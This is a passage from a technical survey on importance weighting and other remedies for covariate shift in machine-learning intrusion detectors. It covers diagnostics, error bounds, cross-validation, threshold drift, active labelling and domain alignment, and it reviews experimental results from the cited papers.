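For neural networks, their result is that as the penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero, the smallest margin relative to the size of the parameters approaches the same maximum under any such weights. This is weaker than the result for linear models, because two networks could reach the same margin with different decision boundaries.

### Early stopping, penalties and other losses

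In the two-flow example, anything that keeps v small also keeps the threshold away from the midpoint. Early stopping does this, as does L2 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, an L2 coefficient of 0.001 preserved some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, probably because it does not penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, preserved some of the effect in one type of network, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain how.

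Choosing how much regularisation to use is hard. The threshold above is 0.24 or 0.70 depending only on v, so the L2 coefficient partly determines how much the weights matter, although it is unrelated to the difference between source and target traffic. An operator can choose the coefficient and the number of epochs by the weighted error on held-out source flows, as with an SVM's C. Xu and colleagues caution that stopping early or adding a penalty also changes the margins, so increasing the weights' effect does not necessarily lower the target error.

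A different loss function can also make the effect permanent. The theory requires a loss that falls exponentially as the margin grows, as the log loss does. If the loss fell like 1/margin instead, the best threshold in the example would be 0.36 however large v became, because the attack's margin would always be √21 times the benign flow's. Such a loss leaves more room around heavily weighted flows, which helps if other target flows are scattered around them. Squared error doesn't have this advantage, because a network that reproduces every label exactly has zero loss under any weights. Kimura and Hino describe another method, importance tempering, which adjusts the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities instead of multiplying the loss.

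Removing training examples has a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed most images of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss did not undo this shift. Sampling flows in proportion to their weights does not have the same effect as removing some of them, because training still uses nearly every flow eventually and a flexible network will fit it.

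An operator could instead draw one subsample before training. With 9,000 A flows and 1,000 B flows, keeping every B flow and one in every 21 A flows gives the target's mix of 30% A and 70% B. Doing so discards 86% of the labelled data, so subsampling is practical only when the source sample is very large.

### Noisy flow records

The argument that the weights lose their effect depends on the network eventually fitting every training label. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the image labels and still found that weighting had little effect, because the network memorised the wrong labels. But many flow records have identical features, and no network can fit both labels when two identical records are labelled differently.

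Such conflicts do not restore the effect of importance weights by themselves. Suppose 7 of 10 identical flows are attacks. They all have the same importance weight w, so their total loss at a predicted attack probability p is

w [−7 log p − 3 log(1 − p)]

which is lowest at p = 0.7 for any positive w. A class weight of 3 on attacks would move the best p to 0.875. Class weights can therefore change the predictions on noisy flows where importance weights would not.

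Importance weights matter when the network is misspecified, meaning that it cannot fit different kinds of traffic independently. For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues show that the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that depends on the non-separable examples. A small network trained for a few epochs on millions of flows may be in a similar position, and its training loss gives some indication of whether it is.

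The theory also excludes networks with bias terms, which most networks have, and weights of exactly zero, which KMM can produce. Giving a flow zero weight removes it from training, which can change the final boundary even if the network fits every other flow.

An operator needs no target labels to check whether the weights lose their effect during training. The operator trains a weighted and an unweighted network from the same starting point and compares their alarms on target traffic after each epoch. The weights have lost their effect if the two sets of alarms differ at first but later differ no more than those of two unweighted networks with different starting points.

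### A re-examination under covariate shift

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated several of Byrd and Lipton's experiments and added one on covariate shift. In the repeated cat-and-dog test, with weights of up to 128 to 1, the differences between weightings disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation preserved some of the effect when the classes were balanced, but not when one class was scarce in the training data. But on a simple two-dimensional dataset with ten times as many examples of one class as of the other, weighting still improved a small network after 10,000 epochs.

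For the covariate-shift test, Vo merged cats and dogs into one class, "animal", and cars and trucks into another, "vehicle". The proportions within each merged class differed between training and test data. For example, one set might have more cats than dogs while the other did not. Vo could compute the weights directly from these proportions. The weighted network, the unweighted network and a network trained without shift all had a test accuracy of about 50.3%.

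The network trained without a shift did no better than the others, so the shift caused no loss that weighting could recover. Vo blames the variety within the merged classes and suggests the data may not have suited the question. A mistake elsewhere in the experiment seems at least as likely, because Byrd and Lipton's similar network distinguished cats from dogs, probably a harder task, with an accuracy of at least 80%. The result is therefore not evidence against weighting under covariate shift.

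### Features that depend on the weights

Estimating weights from raw data becomes unreliable as the number of features grows. A trained network's hidden layers can represent each example with fewer numbers, and weights estimated from that representation might be more accurate. But a network trained without weights learns features suited to the source data. Fang and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because estimating good weights requires a well-trained network, which itself requires good weights.

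Their solution, dynamic importance weighting, updates both in turn. For each mini-batch, the method

1. passes a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples through the current network,
2. runs KMM on the network's outputs to get weights for the source batch,
3. updates the network with the weighted loss, treating the weights as fixed.

Kernel mean matching (KMM) can match either the hidden-layer outputs of the training examples, separately for each class, or their losses to those of a small target sample. Both versions need labels for that sample. Under covariate shift, an operator could match the hidden-layer outputs without separating them by class, which would require only unlabelled target traffic.

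On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels randomly changed, KMM on the raw images gave 44.3% accuracy. Estimating the weights once, from the losses of a network trained without weights, gave 76.4%, and updating them during training gave 80.4%. The method chose weights that made the training data match 1,000 correctly labelled images. Wrong labels are a form of concept shift, not covariate shift. The method gave mislabelled images low weights, and weights close to zero nearly remove an example from training, which may be why the gain from weighting did not vanish.

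When they instead made some classes 100 times rarer than others in the training data, the differences were small. On a dataset of clothing images, accuracy was 84.0% with dynamic weights, 83.5% without weights and 83.3% with the true weights. With classes 200 times rarer, the figures were 81.4%, 79.1% and 80.2%. The standard deviations were one to two percentage points. If even the true weights barely help, more accurate estimates are unlikely to help much either.

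Matching losses has another weakness under covariate shift, because it gives an A flow and a B flow with the same loss the same weight, even if one is rare in the target and the other common. Once the network fits all the source flows, their losses are all close to zero and can't be used to tell which flows resemble target traffic. Matching hidden outputs by class avoids this but needs enough flows of each class in every batch, which is difficult when attacks are rare.

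Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, made the method faster by starting from the previous weights and taking only one or a few small steps to improve them in each batch. The new version can also use the KLIEP or LSIF objective in place of KMM. In one test on the clothing images, the time per epoch with KMM fell from 23 to 7 seconds, and accuracy was almost unchanged (77.7% against 78.1%). On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with 40% of labels changed, the KLIEP version reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 57.7% without weights. These tests again covered only wrong labels and changed class shares.

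### Weighting in a latent space

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, avoid the alternation by training in three separate stages. The first stage uses labelled source data to train a network R that compresses the p input features into a latent representation R(x) of d numbers. R is trained to make R(x) statistically dependent on the label while keeping its distribution close to a standard normal. The second stage trains a source-versus-target classifier on R(x) and converts its output into weights. The third trains the final classifier on R(x) with the weighted loss. In the version they analyse, each stage uses its own data, so errors in one stage do not depend on the sample used in the next.

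The representation has to be sufficient, meaning that once R(x) is known, the other features give no further information about the label. With n labelled source examples in the last stage, m examples in the second and a smoothness parameter β, the expected gap between the classifier's target loss and the lowest possible loss is then at most of order

n^(−β/(2β+d)) + m^(−β/(2β+d))

apart from logarithmic factors. If the second stage used the original features, the exponent of m would contain p instead of d. The difference can be enormous. With β = 2, 40 input features and 5 latent ones, halving the second term takes about 23 times as much data in the latent space and about 4 million times as much in the original space. These are upper bounds, and they also require smooth density ratios that are bounded above and below.

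Latent weights also vary less than weights based on all the features. Suppose the target network has more traffic at night, but the hour has no bearing on whether a flow is an attack. The full-feature weights would still vary with the hour, which adds noise without correcting anything. A sufficient representation can leave out the hour, and each latent weight is then the average of the full-feature weights over all flows with the same R(x).

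Jiao and colleagues calculate the effect of irrelevant shifts in a simple model where each feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and has density 1 + τ(2x − 1) in the target. Each irrelevant feature that shifts this way multiplies the main error term of ordinary weighting by 1 + τ²/3. With τ = 0.5, twenty such features increase it about fivefold, whereas latent weighting is unaffected.

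They compared four methods on two simulated datasets, three small medical ones and Office-Caltech, a set of object photographs from four sources. The table gives their reported accuracy on target data, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Latent weights | Original-space weights, learned features | No weights, learned features | Original-space weights, original features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
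| Circle (simulated) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (simulated) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Latent weighting had the highest accuracy on all six datasets. Comparing it with the third method isolates the effect of the weights, which was a gain of 11 points on Blood, 6 on Moon and at most 3.3 on the others. Some of these smaller gains may amount to a single test example. The breast cancer scores correspond to 59, 58, 58 and 57 correct out of 64, and the Haberman scores to 21, 20, 20 and 15 out of 30. The experiments also softened the weights by raising them to a power of at most 1, chosen separately for each dataset, so they do not test the exact method the theory covers.

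Latent weighting largely lost its advantage when the network started from features pretrained on ImageNet. It then had lower accuracy than unweighted training on three of the four Office-Caltech sources (85.9% against 95.8%, 76.9% against 87.5%, and 83.4% against 100%) and higher accuracy on the fourth (100% against 91.5%).

Flow records resemble the small medical tables more than photographs, but sufficiency is hard to satisfy in intrusion detection. The first stage learns from source labels, so it keeps whatever features predict them. On UNSW-NB15 it could keep the time-to-live counter, and the weights would then mostly reflect a difference between testbeds. It may also discard features that reveal only attacks missing from the source. If the source attacks are all floods, the representation may keep little besides traffic volume, and malware that contacts its controller through a few small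 name lookups would look the same as benign traffic. The latent distributions could then overlap well even if the original ones do not, so an operator should also check overlap on the original features.

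## Checking the weights before relying on them

Every estimator returns weights, even when the source and target traffic have little in common. An operator can find many of the resulting problems before training, using only the features of the two samples. The checks should use the weights as returned, because rescaling them to average 1 can hide a failure.

### Checks that need no labels

The average weight over source flows should be close to 1. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, note that the true weights average exactly 1 and have variance E[w²] − 1, where E denotes an average over source traffic. In the two-kinds example E[w²] is 5, so with 1,000 source flows the average should fall between about 0.87 and 1.13. An average of 0.6 would suggest missing overlap or too strong a penalty in the estimator. KMM and KLIEP constrain the average on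 the flows they fit, so the operator should check it on held-out source flows instead. This is possible with KLIEP but not with KMM, which gives weights only for the flows it fits.

The operator next sorts the weights, calculates what share of the total belongs to the top 1% of flows, and inspects those records. The weights are suspect if a handful of flows hold half the total, or if the heaviest flows all come from one attack or one fault in the flow meter. The operator can also remove the ten heaviest flows and retrain the detector. If many alarms on target traffic change, the detector depends heavily on those ten flows.

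Cortes and colleagues give an example that fails both checks even with the true weights. The source is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the target has the same mean but a standard deviation of 10. Any target value could occur in the source, but in a typical sample of 10,000 source points, about 70% of the target lies farther from the mean than any sampled point. The weights in such a sample average only about 0.3, and the largest is around 250.

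The effective sample size summarises how unequal the weights are:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single flow has all the weight. In the two-kinds example it is 20% of the sample, so 1,000 weighted flows carry about as much information as 200 unweighted ones. No fixed threshold separates good values from bad, but an operator who would not train a detector on 50 flows should not train one on 10,000 flows with an effective sample size of 50. A high value does not show that the weights are right, since equal weights always give 100%. It also helps to compute the effective sample size as a percentage of n on a tenth of the sample and again on the whole. If the percentage keeps falling as the sample grows, E[w²] may be infinite.

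All three checks use only source flows, so they can miss target traffic that has no counterpart in the source. To find it, the operator measures the distance from each target flow to its nearest source flow. Distances from held-out source flows to the rest of the source serve as a baseline, as long as whole sessions are held out together. If 1% of held-out source flows lie beyond some distance but 20% of target flows do, about a fifth of the target has no similar source flow, and the detector cannot learn about that traffic through weighting.

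Finally, training a new classifier to tell weighted source flows from target flows tests whether the two still differ. If the weights are correct, its weighted accuracy on held-out flows should be close to 50%. In the two-kinds example, correct weights lower the best possible accuracy from 80% to 50%. If 20% of the target were of a kind missing from the source, the best possible accuracy would be 60% even with correct weights for everything else. The new classifier should be of a different type from the model that produced the weights, or it may miss the same differences.

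This test is weaker when the effective sample size is small. With 1,000 held-out source flows, 1,000 held-out target flows, and an effective sample size of 200 (20%) on the source side, chance alone can produce accuracies from 46% to 54%.

### The effect of the number of features

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that adding a feature can never raise the effective sample size in the limit of large samples. In their example, d independent normal features each shift by λ standard deviations, and the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−dλ²) of the sample. If λ is 0.5, the fraction is 8% with 10 features, and with 40 features a million flows have an effective sample size of about 45. *Stratified Learning* (2021) also warns that the variance of weighted risk estimates can rise sharply with the number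 of features.

Maia Polo and Vicente then tested feature selection on ten public datasets, most of which they padded with random noise to 32 features. They created shifts severe enough to push the effective sample size below 1%, and kept the 75 of 7,200 simulated shifts that hurt ordinary training most. Decision trees trained with estimated weights on a few selected features did best. They often beat, by a wide margin, trees trained with the true weights on all the features. The experiment did not include unweighted trees on the selected features, so some of the gain may come from the selection itself.

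Dropping features has its own risk, because it may remove information about the label or make p(y|x) differ between source and target.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Cortes and colleagues bound how far the weighted source error can understate the target error. Suppose the true weights are known and positive, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in the family satisfies

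R_target(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4) √E[w²] × [(q log(2en/q) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

Here R̂_w(h) is the average weighted loss on n source flows, e is the base of natural logarithms, and q is the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. In large samples, E[w²] is n divided by the effective sample size, so the margin grows as the effective sample size shrinks. If we ignore the logarithm, keeping the same margin takes about 8.5 times as many flows when E[w²] rises from 1 to 5, and over 400 times as many when it rises from 1 to 100.

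The bound is loose. With q = 10, E[w²] = 5 and a million source flows, the margin at 95% confidence is still 19 percentage points. For a single classifier chosen in advance, and weights of at most M, there is a tighter margin:

2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2E[w²] log(1/δ) / n)

In the two-kinds example, this is 5.6 points with 10,000 source flows, small enough to be useful for testing a finished detector on flows kept out of training.

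Neither result gives a guarantee when E[w²] is infinite. Cortes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulation that has two features, where source and target are both mixtures of normal distributions. In this simulation, E[w²] is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Weighted training converged fairly quickly when the ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples.

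These guarantees do not account for errors in the estimated weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the existing theory assumes the weights either have an upper limit or are known exactly.

### Clipping, flattening and relative weights

An operator can raise a low effective sample size by making the weights more equal. The options are clipping the weights at a limit C, raising them to a power below 1, and using relative density ratios, whose denominator is a mixture of the source and target densities. All three reduce variance but introduce bias, because the weighted source no longer matches the target.

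The table applies them to the two-kinds example. The error estimates use weights rescaled to average 1, and the estimates in the first row equal the true target errors.

| Weights | A | B | Effective sample size | B's share of the weight | Estimated error, rule 1 | Estimated error, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.33 | 7 | 20% | 70% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 25% | 63% | 19.5% | 6.9% |
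| Clipped at 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 50% | 40% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Flattened, power 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.65 | 61% | 34% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| Relative, half target | 0.50 | 1.75 | 74% | 28% | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% | 4.8% | 9.5% |

Every version except equal weights still leads to choosing rule 2, but the milder ones greatly understate rule 1's error. Mild weights may therefore be good enough for training but unsuitable for estimating how well a detector will do on the target.

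Clipping at C has the same effect on the match as the target weights in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, where each target flow has weight min(C/w, 1). Clipped flows therefore count for less, which is a poor choice if they belong to a new service that the operator particularly wants to protect.

Clipping helps most when the large weights are estimation errors. In the simulation by Cortes and colleagues, where the weights were exact, clipping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it worsened the results. They had more success sorting the weights into equal-sized groups and replacing each weight with its group's average, using cross-validation to choose the number of groups. According to Kimura and Hino, relative ratios have a practical advantage over the other two because a program can estimate them directly without first computing an unstable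 ratio.

### When unweighted training is already good enough

If the model can represent the correct rule, weighting may add variance without removing any bias. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) study kernel ridge regression, which fits a kernel model by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on the model's size. They prove that, with a suitable penalty, the unweighted method achieves the best possible worst-case convergence rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the correct function belongs to the kernel's function space and no weight exceeds a bound B. The method requires B but not the individual weights.

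The best penalty generally becomes smaller as B grows. Ma and colleagues show that least squares with a fixed limit on the function's size can fall short of the optimal rate under covariate shift, although it is optimal without a shift. If the weights have no upper limit but E[w²] is finite, their optimal method does use weights, clipped at a carefully chosen level.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) supports the same position, as its title indicates, for models that contain the correct rule. These results concern how fast the error falls as the sample grows, so weighting could still reduce the error by a constant factor. They also depend on the model being correct, which Yu and Szepesvári considered nearly impossible for kernel models. Kimura and Hino cite a 2023 result by Gogolashvili and colleagues that weighting is still necessary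 for misspecified flexible models.

### Weighted cross-validation and its blind spot

Since theory does not settle whether to weight a particular detector, the operator has to compare candidates. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, introduced the weighted form of cross-validation, which estimates the target error as

(1/k) Σ_j (1/|T_j|) Σ_{(x,y) in T_j} w(x) ℓ(h_j(x), y)

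Here T_1, …, T_k are the parts of the source sample, and h_j is the classifier trained without part T_j. If each part is a single flow and the weights are exact, the expected result equals the expected target error of a classifier trained on n − 1 flows. The proof works for any loss and learning method because the held-out flow is independent of the classifier, so the basic reweighting identity applies to it.

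Sugiyama and colleagues used weighted cross-validation to choose the flattening power for a linear classifier. In a simulation with 500 training examples, the average test error was 10.8% with this method and 13.2% with ordinary cross-validation. The best power for each sample would have given 9.0%.

They also tried weighted cross-validation on 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, where the signals change between sessions. Training with the power it chose beat unweighted training on five sets, lost on one and tied on the rest. Even when they used the test labels to choose the power, weighting helped on only eight sets. The recordings had two to six features, far fewer than flow records have.

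Weighted cross-validation relies on the same weights it is supposed to evaluate. If the estimator gives too little weight to one kind of traffic, that traffic has too little influence on training, and the resulting errors count too little in the cross-validation score. Weighted cross-validation also cannot detect a change in p(y|x), because all its labels come from the source data.

The estimates may also be too optimistic. Kimura and Hino report that Kouw and Loog found in experiments that weighted risk estimates were consistently too low. Very uneven weights are one possible cause. Suppose one source flow in 10,000 is of a kind that makes up 10% of the target traffic, so each such flow has a weight of 1,000. A held-out set of 2,000 source flows has an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case the estimate omits all errors on that 10% of the target traffic.

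### Three stress tests of KMM and KLIEP

Tociu's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Importance Weighting Techniques in Mitigating Sample Selection Bias* (2023), tested importance weighting under poor conditions. Tociu trained logistic regression on artificial data that a linear boundary could not separate, then compared KMM and KLIEP with an unweighted classifier and with one trained on data from the target distribution.

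Tociu made p(y|x) differ between training and target by changing the class shares in training from 50:50 to as uneven as 2:98 while keeping the target balanced. On average over three datasets, neither method differed significantly from the target-trained classifier until one class reached 78% of the training data. Both significantly beat unweighted training once that class exceeded 64% on two datasets and 76% on the third.

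Importance weighting failed when the classes were more uneven. Where the classes overlapped, majority-class examples near the minority class received large weights and outweighed it. More data did not help, because both classes grew in proportion. Weighting by inverse class frequency solved the problem at every class ratio, even without importance weights, as expected when the target has equal classes. An operator whose target has one attack per thousand flows could not use that formula unchanged.

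To test small samples, Tociu reduced the training set from 400 examples to eight. Both methods significantly beat unweighted training over much of that range, but below about 50 examples their accuracy fell steeply and was sometimes worse than without weights. The rule for selecting examples favoured a different region for each class, which generally changed p(y|x) too, so the test doesn't isolate covariate shift. Histogram weights had also lowered accuracy on 400 KDD records.

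The high-dimensional test used between 10 and 50 features. Tociu measured how much of the gap between the unweighted and target-trained classifiers each method closed. From 10 to 50 features, the share KMM closed fell by 41, 27 and 24 percentage points under three selection schemes. KLIEP's share barely changed, but it was never above 8%, so it could not have fallen much. In all three tests, he reported results for the kernel width that performed best, which an operator without target labels could not identify, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

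### Rare attacks and planted traffic

A further problem with intrusion data is that almost all unlabelled target traffic is benign. Suppose attacks make up 20% of source flows and 0.1% of target flows, and the features separate them perfectly from benign flows. The correct weights are then 0.005 for attacks and about 1.25 for benign flows. These weights average 1, none is large, the effective sample size is 80% of the source sample, and no classifier can distinguish the weighted source from the target. But in a source sample of 10,000 flows, the 2,000 attacks have a combined weight of only 10 out of a total of 10,000.

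Those weights are right for minimising the overall error rate, but that is seldom the operator's goal. A simple model could miss the attacks and barely increase that rate. The operator should therefore add up the weight given to each type of attack before training, and may need to penalise missed attacks more heavily.

The weights of individual attack types are also hard to estimate. If an attack accounts for one target flow in 10,000, a target sample of 10,000 flows has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. The estimator may then give the matching source flows weights near zero, effectively removing that attack from the training data. Unlabelled flows are easy to collect, so the remedy is a much larger target sample, if the estimator can process that many.

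An attacker can also add flows to the target sample. In the two-kinds example, weighted training picks rule 2 because only 30% of the target is of kind A. An attacker who sent 1.9 harmless A flows for every genuine target flow would raise A's share to 76%. Weighted training would then pick rule 1, which misclassifies 30% of B flows. The effective sample size would rise from 20% to 82%, so the weights would look more reliable than before. Limiting how many flows any one address can contribute and comparing weights estimated on different days both make this attack harder.

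### Validating on labelled target flows

A labelled target sample provides a check that does not depend on the weights. The difficulty is finding enough attacks. If the detector's recall is r, the number of independent labelled attacks needed to measure it to within ±h at 95% confidence is about

k = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / h²

Estimating a recall near 90% takes 35 labelled attacks for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, 138 for 5 points and 864 for 2 points. If recall is near 50%, a 5-point margin takes 384 attacks. At one attack per thousand flows, an analyst would have to label about 138,000 randomly chosen flows to find 138 attacks.

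Flows from the same attack campaign do not count as independent. If 140 attack flows come from seven campaigns of 20 flows each, and the detector's results within a campaign have a correlation of 0.5, the 140 flows provide only about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Labelling only the alarms takes much less work, but it measures precision and leaves recall uncertain. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms on 100,000 flows, and 90 of them are real attacks. An analyst then labels 3,000 random flows from the other 99,000 and finds no attacks. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with about 99 missed attacks, so recall could be as low as 48%. Showing that recall is at least 80% would take about 13,000 labelled flows with no attacks among them.

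The operator could also launch known attacks on the target network and count how many the detector catches. This supplies as many labelled attacks as the operator has time to run, but it measures recall only for those attacks.

Choosing between a weighted and an unweighted detector takes far fewer labels than measuring the recall of either. When the two detectors agree on a flow, it contributes equally to both error counts, so the analyst needs to label only the flows on which they disagree. If they disagree on 200 of 100,000 target flows, labeling those 200 is enough to determine which detector caught more attacks in that traffic and which raised more false alarms.

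## Choosing another remedy when weighting does not fit

Importance weighting changes only how much each source flow counts in training. If a labelled target sample suggests a cause other than covariate shift, the operator needs a remedy for that cause. The easiest remedies change how the operator turns the classifier's scores into alarms, without changing the classifier itself.

### Correcting for a new share of attacks

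By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flow is an attack equal the overall odds of an attack multiplied by p(x|attack)/p(x|benign). Label shift leaves that ratio unchanged, so the operator can convert the classifier's odds directly:

target odds = source odds × [π_target / (1 − π_target)] / [π_source / (1 − π_source)]

where π_source and π_target are the shares of attacks in the two kinds of traffic. This is prior correction. For the failed-login pattern from earlier sections, it turns odds of 30 to 1 (97%) on balanced data into odds of 30/99 (23%) where attacks make up 1% of traffic.

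The correction multiplies every flow's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how the detector ranks flows. Correcting the probabilities and flagging anything above 50% is the same as keeping the uncorrected probabilities and raising the threshold to 99%. The best threshold also depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If it is 20 times as bad, the operator should flag any flow with a corrected probability above 1/21, which corresponds to an uncorrected probability of 83%, and the failed-login pattern would still raise an alarm.

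Prior correction requires accurate probabilities on source traffic, and π_source must be the share of attacks that the classifier effectively trained on. For example, Bouke and colleagues gave attack and benign flows equal total weight when they trained LightGBM on CIC-IDS2017, so π_source is 50% even though only 20% of the flows were attacks.

The operator also has to know π_target. If the detector has recall r and false-alarm rate f on source traffic, and flags a share q of target flows, then under label shift

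π_target = (q − f) / (r − f)

Lipton and colleagues use the same idea for any number of classes. When attacks are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. With a detection rate r of 0.9, a false-alarm rate f of 1% and one attack per thousand flows, a rise in the target's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would double the estimated share of attacks.

### A threshold that no longer fits

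A threshold can also fail because the detector's scores have drifted. Bouke and colleagues extended their time-split test on CIC-IDS2017 by freezing the trained LightGBM detector and replaying all 703,000 Friday flows in order. They compared conventional flow features with a set that adds entropy features, which describe how varied a flow's packets are. With either set, the detector again caught only 8% of attacks at the usual threshold of 0.5.

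The ranking degraded much less. The AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign flow, was 0.84 with conventional features and 0.86 with the combined set. Most attacks still scored higher than most benign flows, but they scored below the threshold.

Bouke and colleagues also tried a threshold chosen on the training data to maximise recall minus the false-alarm rate. For the combined features, this threshold was 0.705, and recall stayed at 8%. A higher threshold could not have helped, because the scores of Friday's attacks had fallen. They did not test a threshold fitted to Friday's traffic, so it is unclear how much a lower one would improve recall or how many false alarms it would cause.

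An AUC of 0.84 can still mean many false alarms. If attack and benign scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread, catching half the attacks would mean flagging 8% of benign flows, and catching 80% would mean flagging 29%. With one attack per thousand flows, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real attacks even at the 8% rate.

The replay also shows that one threshold may not suit a whole day. In six of the 20 time windows, attacks made up 46% to 99% of the flows and recall never exceeded 0.5%, although AUC was 0.68 to 0.96. In the next six windows, recall was 10% to 25%. Bouke and colleagues attribute the earlier burst to distributed denial of service and the later one to port scanning, but their recall by attack type (18% for denial of service and 0.1% for scans) suggests the opposite order.

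Without labels, an operator can still choose a threshold based on how many alarms analysts can handle. If 0.1% of target flows exceed the threshold and attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.1%. This method does not measure recall. The operator should set the threshold using traffic from a long period so that a single flood does not determine it.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a detector that ranks attacks poorly against benign traffic. Bouke and colleagues withheld attack families from training, and recall on those families was zero. On the same families, a random forest with conventional features had an AUC of 0.43, worse than guessing, and LightGBM had 0.76.

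Score drift alone can also distort a test of importance weighting. If weighting raises all the scores, recall at a threshold of 0.5 will rise even if the ranking is no better. A fair test sets the weighted and unweighted detectors to the same false-alarm rate on target traffic, then compares their recall.

### Labelling the traffic that the source lacks

When the target carries traffic with no counterpart in the source, the direct remedy is to label some of that traffic and retrain. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents NetGuard, a system that chooses which flows an analyst should label.

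NetGuard fits one Gaussian mixture, a density made of several bell-shaped components, to the source flows and another to the target flows. It scores each target flow by its log-likelihood under the target mixture minus its log-likelihood under the source mixture, which is the logarithm of an estimated importance weight. The highest-scoring flows go to the analyst for labeling, so the new labels cover regions where weighting would rely on very few or no source flows.

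After adding the labelled flows to the training set, NetGuard uses a generative model to produce synthetic examples of any class that makes up less than 5% of the set. A separate classifier removes synthetic attacks that look benign. The generator learns from labelled flows, so it can add examples of rare attacks but not of attacks that nobody has labelled.

Gupta and colleagues tested NetGuard on a small neural network that classifies traffic as benign or as one of ten types of attack. The table shows F1 in percent. Methods that use target labels have them for 1% of the target data, except full retraining, which uses 70%. UGR'16 consists of traffic records from a Spanish internet provider.

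| Source and target | No adaptation | Selected labels | Labels and synthetic flows | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 60.6 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to CIC-IDS2017 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| UGR'16, July to August | 68.8 | 70.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 |

Selected labels accounted for most of the gain between the Canadian datasets. On UGR'16 they added less than two points, while the synthetic flows added 19. With XGBoost instead of the neural network, the selected labels raised F1 on UGR'16 from 74.3% to 90.6%, so how much the labels help depends heavily on the classifier.

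How flows are selected for labeling seems to matter less than having labels at all. CLUE, an existing method that selects varied flows the classifier is uncertain about, reached 79.7% on the 2018 data and 96.0% on the 2017 data with the same number of labels. Gupta and colleagues' main comparison includes neither random selection nor importance weighting.

These results also come from traffic with an unusually high share of attacks. About 77% of the flows in the 2018 sample were attacks, as were about 560 of the 800 or so flows that NetGuard selected. If only one flow in a thousand were an attack, 800 random flows would contain about one, and a selection method would find more only if attacks looked more unusual than new benign services. Even on this sample, the reported false-positive rate was 25% after adaptation, down from 55%.

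An operator who uses such a score should first group similar flows and then label a few from each group. Otherwise, near-identical flows from one new backup service could fill the list of flows to label.

### Stable features and alignment

If attackers change how their attacks look, the operator can try to rely on features that the attackers cannot easily change. For example, padding packets changes a password-guessing tool's byte counts, but trying 10,000 passwords still takes 10,000 attempts. Retraining on stable features needs no target labels, but Atif and Ali's results suggest that choosing those features without target labels is difficult.

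Alignment methods instead learn a transformation after which source and target flows look alike, then train the classifier on the transformed source flows. Wang (2026), in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, does this for networks that control gas pipelines and water tanks. The two systems need not have the same features. The method

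1. compresses each system's features to the same number of dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most,
2. groups the flows of each system into clusters, each represented by a typical flow,
3. matches every target cluster to the source cluster with the nearest typical flow,
4. learns a projection that brings matched flows together while keeping source attacks separate from benign source flows.

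Wang reports accuracy up to 49% higher than five baselines, with clustering contributing up to 26% on some tasks. The matching step has two weaknesses. First, the method compresses each system's data separately, so the first dimension might mostly reflect pressure readings in one system and message timing in the other. Clusters that are close together may therefore not be similar. Second, the method matches every target cluster to a source cluster, even if the target cluster contains an attack unlike anything in the source. If the nearest source cluster is benign, alignment trains the classifier to accept that attack.

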